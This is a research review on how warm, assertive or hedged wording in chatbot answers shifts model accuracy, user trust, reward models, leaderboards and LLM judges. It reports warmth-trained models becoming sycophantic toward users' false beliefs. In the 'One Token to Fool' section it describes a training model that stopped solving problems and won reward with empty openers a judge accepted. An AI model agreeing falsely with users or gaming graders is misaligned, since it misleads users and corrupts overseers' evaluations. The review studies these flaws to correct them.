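In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to try out a new AI health assistant by sending it one question from a prepared set. The assistant replied with misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. One of its false claims was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*).

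People trusted the more conversational version more. Liao and Sundar trace this to the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical and can't make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made people less likely to apply it. But whether ginger cures cancer has nothing to do with detecting emotions, so seeming less mechanical is no good reason to believe a machine's answer about it.

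All the answers in the experiment were false, so it can't show whether a conversational style also increases trust in true ones. If it does, the style makes people trust answers more whether or not they are true, as warmth seems to have done in the experiment with six questions.

The experiment also tested ways of prompting people to check. Some participants saw only a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had to press a button that checked the answer against evidence. A third group could choose whether to press it, and nearly half did. A fourth group had no such tool. The warning icon did not lower trust, which fell only among people who used the button. People who choose to check may already be more doubtful, so the group that had to check provides better evidence that checking itself lowers trust.

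Other research also suggests that warnings alone do little. In *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues told some of their 508 participants that a chatbot's training data was uncertain. The warning had no significant effect on how credible participants found the chatbot's information about sunscreen. In *Determinants of Verification Behavior in Generative Search*, Knor, Reiss and colleagues (2026) found that cues inviting people to verify an AI search result did not make them more likely to do so. People checked mainly when they already doubted the information. A style that removes doubt could therefore make a voluntary checking tool less useful, although warmth did not detectably reduce checking in the one experiment that logged people's browsing.

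### Training a model to be warm

All these experiments either fixed what the chatbot said or did not measure accuracy. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested whether warmth changes the content of answers by training five models to be warmer: GPT-4o, two versions of Llama, Mistral-Small and a Qwen model. The smallest had 8 billion parameters and the largest had far more.

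The researchers used *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains an existing model further on examples of the desired replies. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT, containing 3,667 replies, and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its meaning and facts. The rewrites were more empathetic, validating and informal. The researchers trained each model on the examples twice, by which time its warmth had nearly stopped rising. They measured warmth by calculating whether a small language model gave a text a higher probability after words such as "My friend said" than after "The stranger said". Human raters confirmed that the trained models sounded warmer.

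They then compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions and counted wrong answers:

| Questions | Average rise in error rate after warmth training |
|---|---|
| Medical exam questions, reworded as a user would ask them | 8.6 percentage points |
| Questions that invite common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
| Questions about conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| General knowledge | 4.9 points |

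After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, error rates rose by an average of 7.4 percentage points. The original models' error rates were between 4% and 35%, so the proportional increase was large, averaging 60% across tasks.

These figures are easy to confuse. If a model's error rate rises from 20% to 27.4%, its errors increase by 7.4 percentage points, or 37%, and its accuracy falls by about 9%. In a press release, Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) say that warmth training makes chatbots "up to 30% less accurate". The paper's abstract gives error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher. Those figures are well above the averages for plain questions, and presumably come from the models and conditions with the largest gaps.

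The Oxford Internet Institute's *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (2026), a web summary of the research, illustrates one such error. When asked whether coughing prevents a heart attack, most models reply that the claim is a hoax, but a warm model might call coughing "an interesting response" and discuss it as if it could help.

### Sad users and false beliefs

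People often tell a chatbot how they feel or what they already think. Ibrahim and colleagues added such remarks to the same questions. When the user expressed sadness, the gap between warm and original models widened from 7.4 points to 11.9. Anger and happiness did not change the gap significantly, and it narrowed to 5.2 points when the user admired the model or deferred to it.

The researchers also added false beliefs to the questions, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Both kinds of model made more mistakes after such remarks, but the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. When the user expressed both an emotion and a false belief, the difference was 12.1 points. This tendency to go along with a user's belief, whether or not it is right, is called *sycophancy*.

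Ibrahim and colleagues suggest two explanations but did not test either. People soften hard truths to protect a relationship, especially with a friend who is struggling, and a model that learns to write warmly from human text may learn to do the same. Human raters may also have preferred warm replies to correct ones when the two conflicted, and so taught models to favour agreement.

### Whether warmth is to blame

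Any fine-tuning can damage a model, so the researchers needed to show that warmth caused the loss of accuracy. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, meaning direct, concise and emotionally neutral. Across conditions, the cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The cold models always made fewer errors than the warm ones, significantly so in 79% of comparisons. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and arithmetic, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on broad knowledge. The warm models gave shorter answers, but after adjusting for length, their error rates were still 7 points higher than the originals'.

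Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, object that the comparison lacked a group trained on the original replies, with no change of tone. Old ChatGPT conversations differ from factual tests in many ways, and training on them could make a model worse at such tests whatever its manner. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and trained three small models on the original replies and on warm rewrites. On three of the question sets that both teams used, accuracy changed as follows, in percentage points:

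| | Llama: original replies | Llama: warm | Qwen: original replies | Qwen: warm | DeepSeek: original replies | DeepSeek: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | −2 | −6 | −5 | −9 | −14 | −5 |
| Common falsehoods | −9 | −9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | −2 |
| Medical exams | −2 | −3 | −3 | −4 | −10 | −9 |

Averaged over the nine cases, accuracy fell by 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones, so warmth caused no further loss overall. For these models, training on old conversations was enough to explain the drop.

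That objection is serious, but it doesn't fully explain the earlier results. The cold models in the first study had trained on the same conversations and mostly kept their accuracy. Those three models were much larger than the ones Shi and colleagues trained, and their set of conversations was about a tenth the size, so the conversations themselves may have done less damage. Shi and colleagues also used multiple-choice versions of the medical and common-falsehood questions. A model that must pick an option has less room to please the user than one writing a free reply, and Ibrahim and colleagues found the harm in free replies.

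Instructions can also help separate the explanations, because they change a model's manner without training. When Shi and colleagues told GPT-4o-mini to be warm in every reply, its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73% to 62%. Damage from training can't explain this drop, though the study matched answers strictly to a key and may have marked some correct answers wrong because of their friendly wording. The model scored best when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts. Results for other models were mixed. The instruction to be warm in every reply halved a Llama model's score in medical reasoning but raised its score in arithmetic from 39% to 65%, perhaps because a detailed prompt encouraged it to reason more carefully. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that instructions to be warm could increase errors, but less consistently than training did.

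When Shi and colleagues then trained models on examples closer to the test questions, warm training did little harm to factual accuracy, which suggests that developers can make a model warm without making it much worse at facts. But all three warm models scored 9 to 23 points lower on a test of whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. Versions trained to vary their tone by subject did better on this test in every case. Uniform warmth may thus do more harm to a model's tendency to disagree than to its knowledge.

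To settle the matter, researchers would have to train large models on the original, warm and cold versions of the same replies, then test them with open questions. Both studies also used models that are now well behind the best available, and newer ones may do better.

### When trust rises as accuracy falls

If warmth both increases errors and makes people more likely to accept them, the effects multiply. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its users accept half of the wrong ones. Warmth training adds 7.4 errors, the average increase that Ibrahim and colleagues found. A warm tone also doubles the odds of accepting an error, as in the experiment with six questions, which raises the chance from 50% to 67%. Users would then accept about 18 wrong answers instead of 10.

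| Errors accepted per 100 answers | Users respond as to a neutral tone | Users respond as to a warm tone |
|---|---|---|
| Original model (20 errors) | 10 | 13 |
| Warm model (27.4 errors) | 14 | 18 |

Either effect alone adds three or four accepted errors, and the two together add eight. Users might also accept more right answers. If they accepted 70% of the original model's right answers, and warmth raised agreement by as much as it seemed to in the experiment, they would accept 59 right answers from the warm model compared with 56 from the original. But the share of accepted answers that were wrong would rise from 15% to 24%. These figures combine two uncertain estimates from different models and questions, and the estimate of warmth's effect on readers is the weaker one. If we used the null results from other experiments instead, the right-hand column would be the same as the left.

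In Brunswik's lens model, warmth would then be a cue with negative validity, meaning that warmer answers tend to be less accurate, but readers would treat it as a sign of accuracy. They would judge answers better if they ignored it. Anyone who uses only one chatbot would find this hard to notice, because they would have no colder version of the same model to compare it with.

The combination could be worst for users who already hold a false belief. A warm model is more likely to agree with the belief, and the user then has less reason to doubt the answer. Since people mostly check what they doubt, these users may never look for the evidence that would correct them.

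Nobody seems to have measured both effects of warmth training in the same conversations. Yazan and colleagues decided in advance which answers would be wrong, while Ibrahim and colleagues did not test whether users believed the models' answers. The closest evidence is an experiment by Takayanagi and colleagues, which Yazan and colleagues cite. Participants trusted an extroverted AI financial adviser more even though its guidance was worse, but extroversion is not the same as warmth.

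A direct test would randomly assign people to the original or the warm version of one model, let them ask questions with known answers, and record the model's errors, what people believed and what they checked. Some participants would need to bring their own worries and mistaken beliefs. Warm models did worst with such users, so a trivia quiz would probably miss most of the harm.

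## How human raters reward tone

Developers pay people to compare models' answers, and these raters often know no more about a subject than an ordinary user. If they prefer an answer for its tone, training can make the model use that tone in everything it writes.

### From a choice between answers to a model's style

Developers first train a *base model* to predict text from books and websites, then usually fine-tune it on examples of good replies. The next stage is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer uses many such choices to train a *reward model*, a second model that can score any answer. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

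Reward models usually rely on the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts the difference between two scores, *r*, into a chance of winning:

P(A beats B) = σ(*r*_A − *r*_B) = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the better answer 73%.

Suppose raters respond to only two things, adding 1.0 to an answer's score if it is correct and 0.8 if it sounds assertive. A correct but hedged answer scores 1.0 and a wrong but assertive one scores 0.8, so the correct answer wins 55% of the time. If errors are hard to spot, correctness will affect the raters' choices less, even though they may care about it as much as before. If correctness adds only 0.3, the correct but hedged answer scores 0.3 against 0.8 and wins only 38% of the time.

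In this example, a model always gains 0.8 by sounding sure, however likely it is to be wrong. It could learn when to hedge from the scores only if hedging lowered the score of a right answer and raised the score of a wrong one. This requires raters to notice which answers are wrong.

Training can turn a majority preference among raters into near-universal behaviour in the model. RLHF usually includes a penalty, with strength *β*, for moving far from the starting model. At the best balance between score and penalty, a lead of *d* points multiplies the odds of an answer by *e*^(*d*/*β*). With the weights above, raters choose an assertive answer over an equally accurate hedged one 69% of the time, which corresponds to a lead of 0.8 points. If *β* is 0.2, the assertive answer's odds rise by a factor of *e*^4, or about 55, so a model that began by asserting half of its answers would end up asserting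 98% of them. Real training may stop well short of this.

### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, measured how much correctness matters to raters and whether tone hides errors from them. They collected news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions from several models. One group of crowdworkers scored the overall quality of each answer from 1 to 5, and another marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. False statements and misrepresentations of material in the request lowered it much less.

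The crowdworkers' general impression of an answer also affected their judgement of its facts. As an attention check, the researchers included some answers that a model had written for a different request. Crowdworkers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in them, although they had been told to judge the facts regardless of the request.

To vary assertiveness, the researchers gave the models instructions that the crowdworkers could not see. One told a model to answer in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if it didn't know the topic. Another told it to be authoritative, assertive and persuasive, as if it knew the topic very well. A separate group of raters confirmed that the instructions changed how assertive the answers sounded. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves, to estimate how many errors the crowdworkers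 should have found:

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 5 points |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% | 16 points |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 22 points |

The crowdworkers ranked the three kinds of answer in exactly the wrong order. In the cautious answers, they reported more than half as many errors as the researchers did, but in the assertive answers they reported less than a tenth as many. The gap also widened for answers that misrepresented the request, from 6 points with the cautious instruction to 17 with the assertive one. The crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and were paid 60 pence per pair of answers. They may have seen little reason to look up a claim that sounded certain.

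Besides changing the tone, the cautious instruction raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison, and including them hardly changed the conclusions. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer claims that could be wrong. Errors may be easier to find in a short answer, which could explain part of the smaller gap. The researchers knew what they were testing, and their own figures are rough. They divided 300 answers among five instructions, so each figure comes from about 60 answers at most and could easily be off by ten points.

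Quality scores correlated with assertiveness (0.68), but this is hard to interpret because the content of the answers changed too. When someone asked how to make sloe gin, one model following the cautious instruction gave a disclaimer about its limited knowledge and then instructions for making ordinary gin. A rater might give that answer a low score because it didn't answer the question, rather than because it was cautious.

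The other two instructions asked for short, simple words, as if to a child, or for long words and technical terms, as if from an expert. Crowdworkers reported about as many factual errors in the simple answers (5.1%) as in the technical ones (4.4%). The researchers found somewhat fewer in the technical answers (18.6%) than in the simple ones (25.0%). Technical language therefore didn't hide errors as assertiveness did, which is consistent with there being only weak evidence that formal prose wins undeserved trust.

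### Where models lose their hedges

If raters penalise hedges, models should hedge less after RLHF. Zhou and colleagues compared three versions of GPT-3: the base model, one fine-tuned on instructions and one that had also gone through RLHF. When asked to express their certainty, the first two used more weakeners than strengtheners, while the RLHF version did the reverse. Meta's LLaMA-2 models showed the same reversal between the base versions and the chat versions, which had gone through both fine-tuning and RLHF. Only the GPT-3 comparison therefore points to RLHF in particular, and its three versions may have differed in other ways.

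The researchers then examined a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They gave it questions about capital cities with replies in 30 common phrasings. Plain replies scored 4.03 on average, replies with strengtheners (phrases that express certainty) scored 0.82, and replies with weakeners (phrases that express uncertainty) scored −1.86.

Finally, the researchers looked at four datasets of paired answers that the OpenAssistant project had used to train this reward model. Weakeners appeared in 4.47% of the answers that raters chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. In direct comparisons, raters chose answers with weakeners 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones with strengtheners. But they preferred plain answers to those with strengtheners, so they were biased against expressions of doubt without particularly favouring expressions of certainty. This bias is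 still enough to cause overconfidence, because readers treat a plain statement as a confident one.

The reward model penalized hedges far more than the raters did. On average, it scored plain replies 5.89 points higher than hedged ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap would mean that raters chose the plain reply more than 99% of the time, but in the data their preference was modest. The short replies about capitals may have been unlike the longer answers in the training data, so the scores may be a poor guide to how the reward model treats a hedge in a long answer. They do suggest that a reward model can magnify a small bias before RLHF increases it further.

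These datasets also can't show that raters dislike the hedges themselves. A model may hedge more when its answer is poor, and raters may reject the answer because it is poor. The raters' choices would then be sensible, but a reward model could still learn to penalise hedging rather than poor quality.

### Whether any raters favour caution

Raters in different settings seem to want different things. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven preference datasets without deciding beforehand what to look for. They trained a program to find the main ways in which paired answers differed, and had a language model describe each difference in words. They then estimated how much each difference changed an answer's chance of winning, allowing for length:

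| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harm | Expresses uncertainty or deflects instead of answering directly | −14 points |
| HH-RLHF | Gives direct advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Reddit posts | Gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit posts | Uses informal language or slang | +7 |
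| Community Alignment, conversations about values | Says that the answer depends on the person | +1 |
| PRISM, also conversations about values | Asserts definitive opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
| PRISM | Keeps a neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| PRISM | Declines to give personal opinions on controversial topics | −14 |

Raters in PRISM preferred neutral answers on contested values. This comes closest to showing that human raters favour cautious answers, but neutrality about values is different from doubt about a fact. A model can be neutral about abortion while stating the law on it with complete confidence. The same raters marked down models that declined to give an opinion, so they wanted neutral answers that still had substance.

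The 14-point penalty in HH-RLHF also needs careful interpretation, because the category combines uncertainty with evasion. A rater might dislike "I'm not sure, but I think it opened in 1869" much less than a reply that changes the subject. Movva and colleagues also removed questions with objectively correct answers, so their results can't show how raters judge hedging in factual answers. They warn that the differences they found may not have caused the raters' choices.

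Ordinary users seem to dislike hedging in AI answers. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), a public website, people type a request, receive answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) used votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate what people want from an answer, and found that they strongly disliked tentative or negative ones. Users preferred complex language in mathematics and coding but usually disliked it in practical advice, so the effect of formality may well depend on the subject.

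Over the same period, answers from OpenAI's and Google's models became more assertive, while the assertiveness of Anthropic's stayed about the same. The increase would be consistent with companies training their models to win votes, but a more assertive tone may also have been justified because the models had improved. Anthropic's results suggest that competition for users doesn't force every developer to make its models more assertive.

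No study seems to have found that human raters prefer hedging in answers to factual questions. AI raters can lean towards hedged answers. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, in a set of image-related answers rated by GPT-4V, the preferred answers contained 1.48 times as many hedges as the rejected ones. A developer who replaces human raters with AI raters may therefore change which tone training rewards.

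### What newer reward models prefer

Reward models have improved since OpenAssistant released its model, but many still penalise hedges. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested that model and four newer ones on questions from four sets, covering mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. They scored right and wrong answers in two forms, one beginning "The answer is" and the other "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They argue that a good reward model should rank the four possibilities in this order:

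right and plain > right and hedged > wrong and hedged > wrong and plain.

Under this ranking, hedging lowers the score of a right answer and raises the score of a wrong one, so a model could score higher by hedging its wrong answers and stating its right ones plainly. But in 19 of the 20 combinations of reward model and question set, the reward models preferred the plain version of a wrong answer to the hedged version. When the right answer was hedged, they ranked it above a plain wrong answer less often, by 22.6 percentage points on average.

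Skywork-Llama-8B, the best of the five on a standard test of reward models, scored a hedged right answer above a plain wrong one only 27% of the time in grade-school mathematics and 46% of the time on a broad exam. Both figures are below half, as in the invented example where raters rarely noticed errors. The OpenAssistant model had the smallest penalty for hedging, at 9 points, but it was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

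Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, give a less one-sided picture. They built RewardHackBench, a set of 1,203 answer pairs, each with one good answer and one deliberately flawed one. Nearly two thirds of the pairs concern law, policy and compliance. Two lawyers wrote or revised the good answers in these fields, and a language model added the flaws while keeping the length and structure similar. In one category, *hedge stripping*, the model removed words such as "likely" and "generally" and stated the conclusions as certain.

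Eight public reward models preferred the properly hedged legal answer in 60% of these pairs on average. Their individual rates ranged from 21% to 77%, and six of the eight were above 50%. Hedge stripping was one of the three or four weakest professional categories for every model. *HARVE* therefore shows that these models don't always penalize caution, but not that they reward it reliably.

The kind of hedge probably explains much of the difference between the two studies. Both tested the same small reward model from Skywork. It scored plain wrong answers above ones opening with "I'm not entirely sure" about 90% of the time or more, yet it scored the hedged legal answers higher in 71% of pairs. "Not entirely sure" expresses doubt about the speaker, whereas "generally" is often part of the correct answer in law, because rules have exceptions. People judging human advisers make a similar distinction.

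RewardHackBench also tests empty caution and several kinds of polish. When a flawed answer replaced legal advice with disclaimers, the eight reward models preferred the real advice in 64% to 99% of pairs. They also preferred plainer versions to ones padded with heavier legal language in 61% to 87% of pairs. But two of the eight preferred answers with invented court cases to sound ones more than half the time. At least some reward models therefore seem to give less undeserved credit to extra jargon than to false references.

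Attempts to remove a preference for polish can go too far. When Fein and colleagues made correct mathematics answers longer without changing the result, the OpenAssistant reward model ranked them above wrong answers 84% of the time, up from 50%. Newer reward models did worse with the longer versions, and one fell from 81% to 56%. Their developers had chosen training data to discourage a preference for length, and the models had learned to penalise length instead.

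### Correcting the raters and the reward model

Some proposed remedies change how raters work. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features, and recommends letting them answer "unsure" without penalty. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) draws on earlier work to argue that choosing between two answers tends to favour the assertive one, and suggests collecting separate ratings as well. Hosking and colleagues recommend training raters and giving them an incentive to be careful. These suggestions are sensible, but a careful rater who can't find the right answer will still have to judge mostly by how the answer reads.

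Another approach is to edit the reward model after training. A typical reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, *h*, and multiplies each number by a weight to obtain the score. Fein and colleagues averaged *h* over hedged answers, subtracted the average over plain versions of the same answers, and scaled the difference to a length of 1. The result, *p*, is a direction that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each answer before scoring it:

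*h*′ = *h* − (*p* · *h*)*p*.

This cut the average penalty for hedging a right answer from 22.6 points to about zero, without lowering average accuracy on a general test of reward models. On average, the edited models preferred plain wording when they could identify the right answer and hedged wording when they could not, which is much closer to the ranking Fein and colleagues wanted.

The edit works less well when a confidence signal already contains useful information. In another test, the researchers attached "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to answers. For one reward model, removing the corresponding directions raised the correlation between the confidence it preferred and whether it had identified the right answer from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the same edit reduced the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a gentler edit left that model's correlation unchanged.

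*HARVE* edits the weights, *w*, instead of each answer's numbers. It looks for pairs where the reward model preferred the flawed answer, and works out the average direction from the good answers to the flawed ones. After doing this for the three or four professional categories where the reward model did worst, it subtracts the part of the weights that lies along those directions:

*w*′ = *w* − *αPw*.

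Here, *P* selects the relevant part of the weights and *α* sets the strength of the edit. If the score is a simple weighted sum, removing a direction from the weights has the same effect as removing it from every answer. The main difference between the methods is therefore how they choose the directions. Fein and colleagues isolate hedging, while *HARVE* searches for whatever caused the reward model's errors.

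In the categories it targeted, the edit raised the reward models' preference for the good answer by 21 points on average. Hedge stripping was one of those categories for all eight models. The gain was 14 points larger than the gain from retraining the models on the same kind of examples. Scores on a separate benchmark also rose slightly on average. However, removing a single direction for general style did almost nothing, so polish does not seem to be one feature that a developer can switch off.

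The edits may also overcorrect. Setting *α* to 1 removes the reward model's response to a direction, and a higher value reverses it. The best settings for the eight reward models ranged from 1.1 to 2.5, so each edited model penalised some features it had rewarded before. The reversal helped on these tests, but a language model trained with the edited scores might learn a new fault, such as adding "generally" where a rule has no exceptions. Neither study trained a language model with its corrected scores, so it is unclear whether the corrections would make models hedge better. Both studies also used public reward models, which may differ from those leading companies use.

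### Style controls in public leaderboards

Leaderboards based on human votes face the same problem, and their operators have tried to correct for it statistically. LMArena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, giving each model a strength that best explains its wins and losses. In 2024 its operators introduced *style control*, which LMSYS (2024) explains as an addition to this calculation. For each vote, the formula includes the difference in style between the answers as well as the difference in strength between the models:

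P(A beats B) = σ(strength_A − strength_B + *γ* × style difference).

The number *γ*, estimated from all the votes, measures how much style affects them. Suppose model A beats model B 60% of the time, a lead of 0.41 on the formula's scale. If A's longer answers account for 0.30 of that lead, only 0.11 remains, and A should win about 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

The original controls covered length and formatting. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, Chen, Chiang and colleagues added the number of emojis and how positive or negative an answer sounds, after noticing that newer models had become more emotionally expressive. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes another leaderboard, which adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load. None of these controls covers hedging or assertiveness directly. Since LMArena's voters dislike tentative answers,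 a model may still be able to climb the rankings by sounding surer than it should.

Controlling for assertiveness would be harder than controlling for emojis, because an emoji rarely helps to answer a question, while a well-placed hedge helps the reader decide which answers to check. A single value of *γ* would treat a hedge on a wrong answer the same as a needless hedge on a right one. It could stop a model from gaining votes by sounding sure, but it couldn't reward the model for being sure only when it is right. Style control also adjusts the ranking, not the votes, so a reward model trained on the original votes will still learn the voters' preferences about tone.

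## How automated judges and rubrics treat cautious wording

Human votes take time and money to collect, so developers often use a language model, called an *LLM judge*, to grade answers instead. It can grade far more answers than people can, and developers use its grades to rank and train models. The judge is often given the correct answer, so an answer's tone ought not to affect its grade.

### What a judge has to decide

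In *reference-based grading*, the judge is given a question, the correct answer and a model's answer, and decides whether the two answers agree. Hedging doesn't change the answer the model gives, but the judge still has to decide whether "I think it was 1869, but I'm not sure" counts as "1869".

In a *pairwise comparison*, the judge picks the better of two answers, often without a reference answer. If it can't tell which is right, tone may influence its choice, as it does for human raters who prefer assertive answers.

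A *rubric* is a list of criteria, each worth some points, and the judge decides which ones an answer meets. A rubric can explicitly reward cautious tone, because one of the criteria may be that the answer includes a caveat.

### Right answers that lose credit for a hedge

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests judges on the first two tasks. The test of reference-based grading uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot gave to factual questions. People had already marked these answers right or wrong. GPT-4o wrote two more versions of each answer, one with a strengthener and one with a weakener, and people corrected any that sounded unnatural. The phrases came from the 20 strengtheners and 20 weakeners that models use most often, in proportion to their frequency.

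For pairwise comparison, the researchers used 823 instructions, each with a right and a wrong answer. They paired plain, strengthened and hedged versions of the right answer with those of the wrong answer in all nine possible ways, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. The first three columns of figures below cover the 844 right answers from GPT-4, and the last two cover the pairs.

| Judge | Accepted when plain | Accepted with a strengthener | Accepted with a weakener | Right answer chosen, both plain | Right answer chosen, only the right one hedged |
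|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% | 77.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% | 88.5% | 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% | 92.9% | 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% | 93.3% | 88.3% |

For every judge, a weakener on the right answer in a pair counted against it two to three times as much as a strengthener did. Most judges ranked plain wording first, strengtheners second and weakeners last, as the OpenAssistant reward model did. The exception was GPT-4-turbo in reference-based grading, which accepted slightly more of GPT-4's answers, both right and wrong, when they were hedged. Larger judges were generally steadier, but GPT-4o rejected far more hedged right answers than Llama-3-70B did.

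GPT-4o also accepted fewer wrong answers when they were hedged, 11% instead of 18%, because hedging made it harsher on all answers, right or wrong. GPT-4's answers were right 84% of the time. At these acceptance rates, GPT-4o would put their accuracy at about 81% in plain wording and 64% with hedges. A developer who trained a model to hedge and then measured its accuracy with this judge could conclude that the training had made the model less knowledgeable.

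Some of the weakeners, such as "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but", come close to a refusal, so a judge might reasonably doubt that the reply commits to anything. But hedging barely affected human graders. Nine people graded 100 of the answers against the references, three for each kind of wording, and their accuracy was 87.3% for plain and strengthened answers and 87.0% for hedged ones. People seem able to ignore the tone when they already have the correct answer, whereas the raters who missed errors in assertive answers had to look up the facts themselves.

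The bias can also reverse a ranking. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, GPT-4o's plain answers beat GPT-3.5-turbo's 58.6% of the time. When the researchers added weakeners to GPT-4o's answers, its win rate fell to 22.8%. Changing the judges' instructions reduced the bias somewhat but did not remove it.

### Newer judges

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, ran a similar test on later models. They took pairs of answers that people had already ranked and used Gemini 2.0 Flash to make the better answer sound less sure and the worse one surer. They then measured how many of each judge's originally correct choices became wrong. This happened to 35.3% of them for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but only 5.9% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 9.0% for Kimi K2, 10.3% for o4-mini and 11.6% for DeepSeek-R1. Some small models trained specifically for judging did much worse. For Prometheus, 68.4%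 of its originally correct choices became wrong.

Even the low figures may overstate the bias in strong judges, because a judge's verdict can also change at random. Across the twelve biases tested, including preferences for length and attractive formatting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts changed from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of about 2 points of accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo's verdicts changed from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right 118 times, a net loss of about 22 points.

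The way the researchers selected pairs has the opposite effect. They kept a rewritten pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still agreed with the original human choice, which left 351 of the 500 pairs. This removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed the quality of the answers, but it would also have removed any in which the tone had misled Gemini. Other strong judges might have failed on those pairs too.

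Judges in 2025 were therefore still biased against hedging, but the bias was much weaker in the best general-purpose models than in small or specialised ones. Models have improved a good deal since, so these figures may not describe the best judges of late 2026. Zhou, Huang and colleagues also reduced the biases by training judges on pairs of answers in which the worse one had the misleading feature, with little loss of general judging ability.

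### Credit for form without content

A judge that is given the correct answer can also mark bad answers as correct. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, discovered this when a training run collapsed. They were training a model to solve problems, using a Qwen judge to reward solutions that matched the reference answer. The model stopped solving the problems and wrote only openers such as "Solution" or "Let's solve this problem step by step", which the judge kept marking as correct.

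The researchers then tested many judges with ten such empty responses to questions from five datasets. The responses included "Thought process:", the word "Solution" in four languages, a colon and a blank space. On one multi-subject dataset, Llama-3-70B accepted them 66% of the time on average, a large Qwen model 51%, and GPT-4o 10%. OpenAI's o1 and Claude 4 accepted them less than 1% of the time on average, though o1 accepted "Thought process:" about 3% of the time.

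Larger judges were often easier to fool, possibly because a capable judge solves the problem itself, finds that its solution matches the reference, and then marks the response as correct. Removing the question from the judge's instructions helped substantially. Having the judge reason first, or taking a majority of several verdicts, did not reliably help.

To fix the problem, the researchers had a model write 20,000 solutions and kept only the first sentence of each, which typically describes a plan without carrying it out. They labelled these sentences as wrong and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. Two judges trained on the combined set rejected nearly all the empty responses, although the larger one still accepted a lone comma 5% of the time on one dataset. The smaller one agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers, so it hadn't just learned to reject more. The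 experiment shows that a response can earn credit for looking like the start of an answer, even when the judge only has to compare it with a reference. It doesn't show that caution earns credit, because an empty opener isn't a hedge.

Programs that check claims against a source document are sensitive to wording in another way. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five of them on 11 datasets of claims that people had labelled supported or unsupported. To measure how closely a claim copied its source, they calculated what share of its adjacent word pairs also appeared in the document. Suppose the document contains the sentence "The canal opened to navigation in November 1869". The false claim "The canal opened to navigation in November 1859" shares six of its seven word pairs with the document, while the true claim "Ships could first use it in late 1869" shares none.

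The programs did worst on claims like these two. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of the unsupported claims that shared most of their wording with the source. They also tended to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. Since medical and legal sources are usually formal, the programs may favour a formal near-copy over an accurate explanation in everyday words. Godbole and Jia did not test formality itself, though.

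### Points for caution in medical rubrics

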